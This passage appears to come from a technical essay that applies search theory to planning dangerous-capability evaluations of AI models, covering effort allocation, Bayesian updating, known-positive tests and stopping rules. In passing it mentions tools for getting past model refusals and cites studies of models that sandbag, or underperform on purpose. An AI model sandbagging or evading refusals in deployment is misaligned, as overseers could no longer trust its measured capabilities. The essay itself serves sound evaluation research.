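Nakai's numerical example has two boxes with equal priors. The detection rate in the first box starts at 1 and rises by 3 per unit of improvement. In the second, it starts at 2 and rises by 2 per unit.

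| Total time | Improving the first box | Improving the second box | Detection with improvement | Detection without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.086 | 0 | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.663 | 0.170 | 94.2% | 87.2% |

With 3 units of time, the best plan uses more than a quarter of that time for improvement and cuts the chance of failure from 12.8% to 5.8%.

The same calculation applies to building a scaffold for AI research in the running example. The detection rate starts at 0.25 per 100 hours. Suppose each 100 hours of engineering adds another 0.25 to that rate. If AI research is allotted 195 hours, the team should spend about 48 of them building, which raises the chance of finding the capability from 39% to 42%. If it is allotted 400 hours, the team should spend 150 building, which raises the chance from 63% to 79%.

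This option also changes the division between domains. The best plan for 600 hours now gives AI research 269 hours instead of 195, with 85 of them for building, and the total rises from 1.055 to 1.090. The team should find the best division by comparing totals, because an improvable tool can produce rising returns. In this example, each extra hour for AI research becomes more valuable between about 100 and 183 hours, because longer testing makes it more worthwhile to improve the scaffold.

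Nakai's result assumes that there is one object, that it doesn't move, and that the searcher knows in advance exactly how much each hour of improvement will raise the rate. It also assumes that improving one box has no effect on the others, and that an hour of improvement costs the same as an hour of search. The last assumption may not hold if engineers build the scaffold and biologists do the testing.

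The most doubtful assumption for elicitation is that testing doesn't help with improvement. Engineers often learn what is wrong with a scaffold by watching it fail, as when a bug cuts off half of the agent's instructions. A team that built for a month without running the model might well improve the wrong things. A more sensible order is to run a small pilot, do most of the building, and then start the main tests.

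The case for improving first also depends on a fixed deadline. Nakai suggests that it is probably not the best plan if the aim is to find the object as early as possible, because it uses so much time at the start. The same concern applies if the release date might move. A team that spends its first 100 hours setting up biology tests and then loses the rest of its budget has found nothing, whereas 100 hours of cyber tests would have had a 63% chance of finding a cyber capability if one existed.

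### A tool that several domains share

An agent scaffold, a system for managing long runs or a better way to get past refusals may help in several domains at once. Nakai's model leaves this out, but the argument for improving first still holds, because a shared tool that never lowers a rate can't make later searches worse either. The tool's value is now the sum of its gains in every domain, and the team has to compare that total with the value of direct testing.

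Suppose a scaffold takes 100 hours to build and nothing else takes time to set up. The scaffold raises the detection rate by 50% in cyber, 10% in biology and 40% in AI research, but has no effect in persuasion. The table shows the best total for the remaining 500 hours, first counting the scaffold's gain in only one domain and then counting all three gains.

| Where the scaffold helps | Harm-weighted detection |
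|---|---|
| Cyber only | 1.017 |
| Biology only | 0.977 |
| AI research only | 1.014 |
| All three | 1.099 |
| No scaffold, 600 hours of testing | 1.055 |

The scaffold is worth building for the three domains together, but not for any one of them alone. If each domain's specialists decided separately, all three groups would therefore choose not to build it. Once it is built, the best plan is to spend 126 hours testing cyber, 196 on biology and 178 on AI research.

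To screen such proposals quickly, the team can multiply the hours it would spend in each domain by the percentage increase in the detection rate there, then add the results. The best 500-hour plan without the scaffold spends 155, 207 and 138 hours on the three domains, so the scaffold is worth about 78 + 21 + 55 = 154 hours of testing, which is more than the 100 hours needed to set it up. Because returns diminish, the estimate is somewhat too high for large improvements, so the full calculation is needed when the result is close.

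If a tool raises every rate by the same proportion, a team can calculate exactly how much time is worth spending on it. With rates 25% higher, 500 hours of testing are equivalent to 625 hours without the tool. For a team with 600 hours, it is worth spending up to 120 hours on the tool, because the remaining 480 hours of testing would be equivalent to 600 without it.

Gains are unlikely to be so even. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold on five benchmarks and let the models submit repeated answers, which raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from repeated answers was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it wasn't. This feedback had no clear effect on three of the other four benchmarks. These benchmark gains don't convert directly into detection rates, but they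 suggest that a team should try a shared tool briefly in each domain instead of assuming that a large gain in cyber will carry over to biology.

The scaffold might also turn out to be useless after the team has spent 100 hours on it. The best the team could then do with the other 500 hours is 0.956, so building the scaffold is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above about 70%. A ten-hour prototype that shows whether the idea works could easily be worth the time.

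## Revising the plan as results come in

Under the 600-hour plan, the team can't shift hours away from a capability it has already found. A team that can revise its plan can do better, but it first needs to work out what the results so far imply for each domain.

### The probability that remains

Suppose the prior probability of a capability is p, and the team has spent enough effort to find it with probability d if it is there. There are two ways to find nothing. Either the capability is absent, which has probability 1 − p, or it is present and the team missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). The probability that it is present after a failed search is therefore

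p′ = p(1 − d) / [1 − p + p(1 − d)]

With an exponential detection function, z units of failed effort multiply the odds that the model has a capability by exp(−az). The cyber capability starts at even odds, and 169 hours of failed elicitation multiply them by 0.184, which leaves a probability of 15.6%. The probabilities for the other domains stay the same, because the capabilities are unrelated and the model may have none of them. In a search for a lost ship, failure in one area raises the probability for the others, because the ship must be somewhere.

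The marginal detection rate after a failure is w p′ a. If the team finds nothing under the fixed plan, these rates are no longer equal. The table compares that plan with one the team revises as it goes, again assuming that the team finds nothing in 600 hours.

| Domain | Fixed plan: hours | Probability left | Next rate | Revised plan: hours | Probability left | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
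| Cyber | 169 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 208 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Biology | 236 | 0.071 | 0.107 | 228 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| AI research | 195 | 0.208 | 0.104 | 163 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

(Rates are per 100 hours, and hours are rounded.)

The fixed plan equalizes the rates at 0.092, but that figure allows for the chance that the team has already found the capability and further work would add nothing. In cyber, this chance is 41% by the end of the 169 hours. If the team has found nothing by then, it can rule out this possibility, and the cyber rate rises to 0.092/0.592, or 0.156.

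### Always working where the rate is highest

Under the revised plan, the team always works in the cell where w p′ a is currently highest. When it finds something, that cell's rate drops to zero and the team moves on. If it finds nothing, it spends 85 hours on cyber before starting biology, compared with 51 in the fixed plan, and starts AI research after 336 hours instead of 259.

If the team finds the cyber capability after 50 hours, it has 550 hours left. If it finds nothing more, it spends about 276 of them on biology and 274 on AI research. This raises the expected harm-weighted detection in those two domains from 0.65 to about 0.75.

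Averaged over all possible outcomes, the rule scores about 1.13, compared with 1.055 for the fixed plan. The fixed plan would need about 680 hours to do as well. The gain is modest, but following the rule requires little more than keeping a spreadsheet up to date.

### Why the rule is optimal

The rule is optimal if the rate in each cell depends only on what has happened in that cell and can only fall as the team works there. The proof divides the effort into hours and considers one possible course of events at a time. In each, the number of hours needed to find each capability is already fixed, if the team could ever find it. Each cell then has a list of rates, one for each successive hour of work. The rates fall along the list and drop to zero after a find.

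Any 600-hour plan collects 600 entries, each time taking the next one on some list. Since every list runs from largest to smallest, the largest entry not yet collected is always next on one of them. The rule takes that entry each time, so it collects the 600 largest entries. No other plan can collect a larger total, however the results turn out.

Each entry is the harm-weighted detection that the team should expect from that hour, given everything it has seen so far. The sum of the entries, averaged over all possible courses of events, therefore equals the expected total harm-weighted detection, which the rule maximizes.

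The same idea appears in research on bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. If the machines' expected payouts are known and only fall with use, always playing the machine with the highest current expected payout is optimal. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to a 2016 paper by Heidari and others.

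The rule still holds when the detection rate is uncertain, as long as the uncertainties in different cells are unrelated. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) proves that the probability of presence times the expected detection rate still only falls as a search continues to fail.

However, *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) shows that the rule can fail when payouts rise with use, as they do in elicitation when there are set-up costs. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) shows that it can also fail when some payouts fall with use and others fall with time. For example, if the outside biologists leave on Friday, the team may be right to start with biology even though cyber has the higher rate today.

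A more common complication is that some capabilities are related. If the team finds that a model can break into ordinary systems, it is more likely that the model can also break into hardened ones, so the rate in the cell for hardened systems goes up. The team should still recalculate the rates, and following them will usually work well, but the proof no longer guarantees that this is the best plan.

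### When the method is to blame

So far, each failure has lowered the probability that the capability is present, but a failure could instead mean that the method doesn't work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that refusals block a method completely, whether or not the capability is present, and that the method's detection rate is 0.5 if it works. The team tries it for 236 hours without success.

| Probability of presence before | Probability of presence after | Probability that the method is blocked (30% before) |
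|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 95% | 91% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 58% |

The more confident a team was that a model had a capability, the more a failed attempt to elicit it counts as evidence against the method. If a strong coding model fails at a simple exploit, the team should therefore suspect the scaffold before revising its opinion of the model.

The analysts on the Flight 447 search made this kind of adjustment for the first aircraft searches after the crash, which found no floating debris for almost six days. Stone and colleagues thought this unlikely if the search had been working as assumed, and put a 70% probability on its having been ineffective for some unknown reason. Even an area that the aircraft had covered perfectly therefore kept at least 70% of its weight relative to areas they hadn't covered. The analysts had more confidence in the later sonar searches, partly because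 the sonar had picked up oil drums and other small objects on the seabed, but they capped the sonar's detection probability at 90% because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be too optimistic.

### Testing the method on a known positive

The oil drums tested the sonar by chance, but a searcher can also set up such a test deliberately. In *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, Kishi and Tatsuno (1981) proposed scattering dummies that look like the real target to the sensor, then estimating how well the sensor works from the number found. The equivalent in elicitation is a *known-positive test*, in which the team applies its method to a model that certainly has a similar capability but doesn't show it by default, and measures how much effort it takes to elicit it.

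For example, suppose the prior is 30% and the detection rate follows the gamma distribution from the pilot calculations with k = b = 1, so its mean is 1 but it is very uncertain. After 1.5 units of failed effort, the probability that the capability is present is about 15%. If the same method then finds a known positive in half a unit, the probability falls to about 10%. If it instead fails to find the known positive in 1.5 units, the probability rises to 21%. The team has no new results from the model it is evaluating, but it can better judge how strongly its earlier failure counts against the capability being present.

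Kishi and Tatsuno found that dummies saved time only when the sensor was quite uncertain and the searcher wanted to be very sure of finding the object. In one of their examples, when the search had to have a 99% chance of finding an object that was there, it took about 1.5 times as long on average without dummies as with them. At 99.9%, it took about three times as long. Below about 95%, dummies didn't help. Adding more dummies made only a slight difference.

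No detection chance in the four-domain example is above 88%, so known-positive tests probably wouldn't shorten the search much. But Kishi and Tatsuno's searcher has only one sensor, while an evaluator whose method fails the test can switch methods. The test also makes a negative result easier to interpret, and one test can inform every cell where the team uses the same method.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general formula for how much evidence a negative result provides. Suppose a procedure elicits harmful output from a dangerous model with probability q1 and from an acceptable one with probability q0. One failure to elicit harm multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1, this is one-ninth. A fixed set of prompts that elicits harm from a dangerous model once in a thousand tries, and from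 an acceptable model half as often, would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. If both probabilities are 0.9, a failure provides no evidence. A known-positive test estimates q1, and the team also needs a known negative to check that its graders don't report a capability that is absent.

The obvious known positives are password-locked models, but they can mislead in both directions. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model's hidden capability is easy to elicit, success shows only that the model was a weak test. The training that hides a capability may also destroy it, in which case even a perfect method would fail. The team should therefore check that the password still restores full performance and that ordinary prompting doesn't.

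The people running a known-positive test should also not know which model has the hidden capability. Several techniques looked promising when Taylor and colleagues tried them after their auditing game, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, and the researchers don't count this as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

A model that sandbags for its own reasons may still differ from one that developers built to underperform. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that testing a few very different examples would largely address this concern. The post also points out that these tests can only measure how well a method recovers performance that somebody has already seen, a problem that seems to have no good solution yet.

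### A stopping tool with a different aim

AISI has released a tool called optstop that also revises a test as results arrive. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, the tool tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score, for each task and each group of tasks. It stops sampling a part of the benchmark when that part's interval is narrow enough or when more data no longer narrows it. If neither happens, the test runs to its full planned length.

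Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. It cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the planned attempts by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

Optstop stops sampling once a score is precise enough, which can be too early or too late in a search for a dangerous capability. Its default target is an interval five points wide, but the difference between 0% and 3% can be all that matters in such a search. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Refusals can also produce a very precise score of zero, and optstop would then stop when the team should be trying another method. If a model instead completes a hazardous task in half of its attempts, optstop keeps sampling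 to estimate the rate more precisely, although the first confirmed success already showed that the model has the capability.

To reduce the risk of stopping before a rare success, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It then needs much more data to stop. None of the nine trials triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the success rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued for 910 attempts and its estimate was close to the true rate.

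However, that simulation turned the safeguard on for any estimate below 10%, not the default 1%. With the default setting, an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard. A team looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold, or turn off early stopping for the hazardous tasks and use optstop only on the ordinary benchmarks. The computing power it saves there can go to longer runs elsewhere.

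### When to end the whole search

The team should stop when the best remaining unit of effort is worth less than it costs. If a guaranteed find of weight 1 is worth V and a unit of effort costs c, this happens when the highest value of w p′ a across all cells and methods falls below c/V.

At the running example's price of $15,000 per 100 hours, a team that has followed the rule for 600 hours and found nothing should continue if V is above about $135,000. If V is $300,000, the team should continue until the highest rate falls to 0.05, which takes about 1,231 hours if it finds nothing. At that point, it would be about to start work on persuasion.

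Tatsuno and Kisi proved that this kind of rule is optimal for a single search area, even when the detection rate is uncertain. Their version also allows the value of a find to fall over time and the cost of searching to rise. The value of a find often does fall in elicitation, since a find a month before release is worth more than one the day before.

The rule can end a search too early when results in one place affect the prospects in another. *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984) gives an example with one target, two boxes and a different reward for finding the target in each. At the start, each dollar of searching returns an expected 90 cents in one box and 98 cents in the other, so under the rule the search would not begin. But searching is worthwhile, because each failure in one box makes the target more likely to be in the other. Unrelated capabilities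 don't have this problem, but related ones might, since a cheap test of a shared skill can be worth running for what it reveals about other cells. Set-up costs again require comparing whole plans.

Another rule is to stop when the probability of every capability is low enough, say 5%. This is easier to explain to outsiders, but it ignores harm and search time. In the four-domain example, it would take about 1,594 hours if nothing were found, and 839 of them would go to AI research because that domain is the slowest to search.

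### What to report

Readers can't interpret a negative result without knowing how the team got it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. For each cell, including any that got no effort, a report should give:

- the hours, computing power and methods that the team used, including set-up
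- the curve of success against effort, and whether it was still rising at the end
- the prior probability, the estimated chance of finding the capability if it was present, and the probability that remains
- the results of any known-positive tests
- the reason the team stopped, such as a find, a deadline or a low marginal rate.

The chance of detection is the most useful of these figures to a reader who disagrees with the team's priors. After 228 hours on biology, the team had about a 32% chance of missing a capability that was present. Starting from a prior of 20%, it reports a 7% probability that the capability is present despite not being found. A reader who thinks the prior should have been 50% can use the same 32% to get a probability of 24%, and may want safeguards that the team would consider unnecessary.
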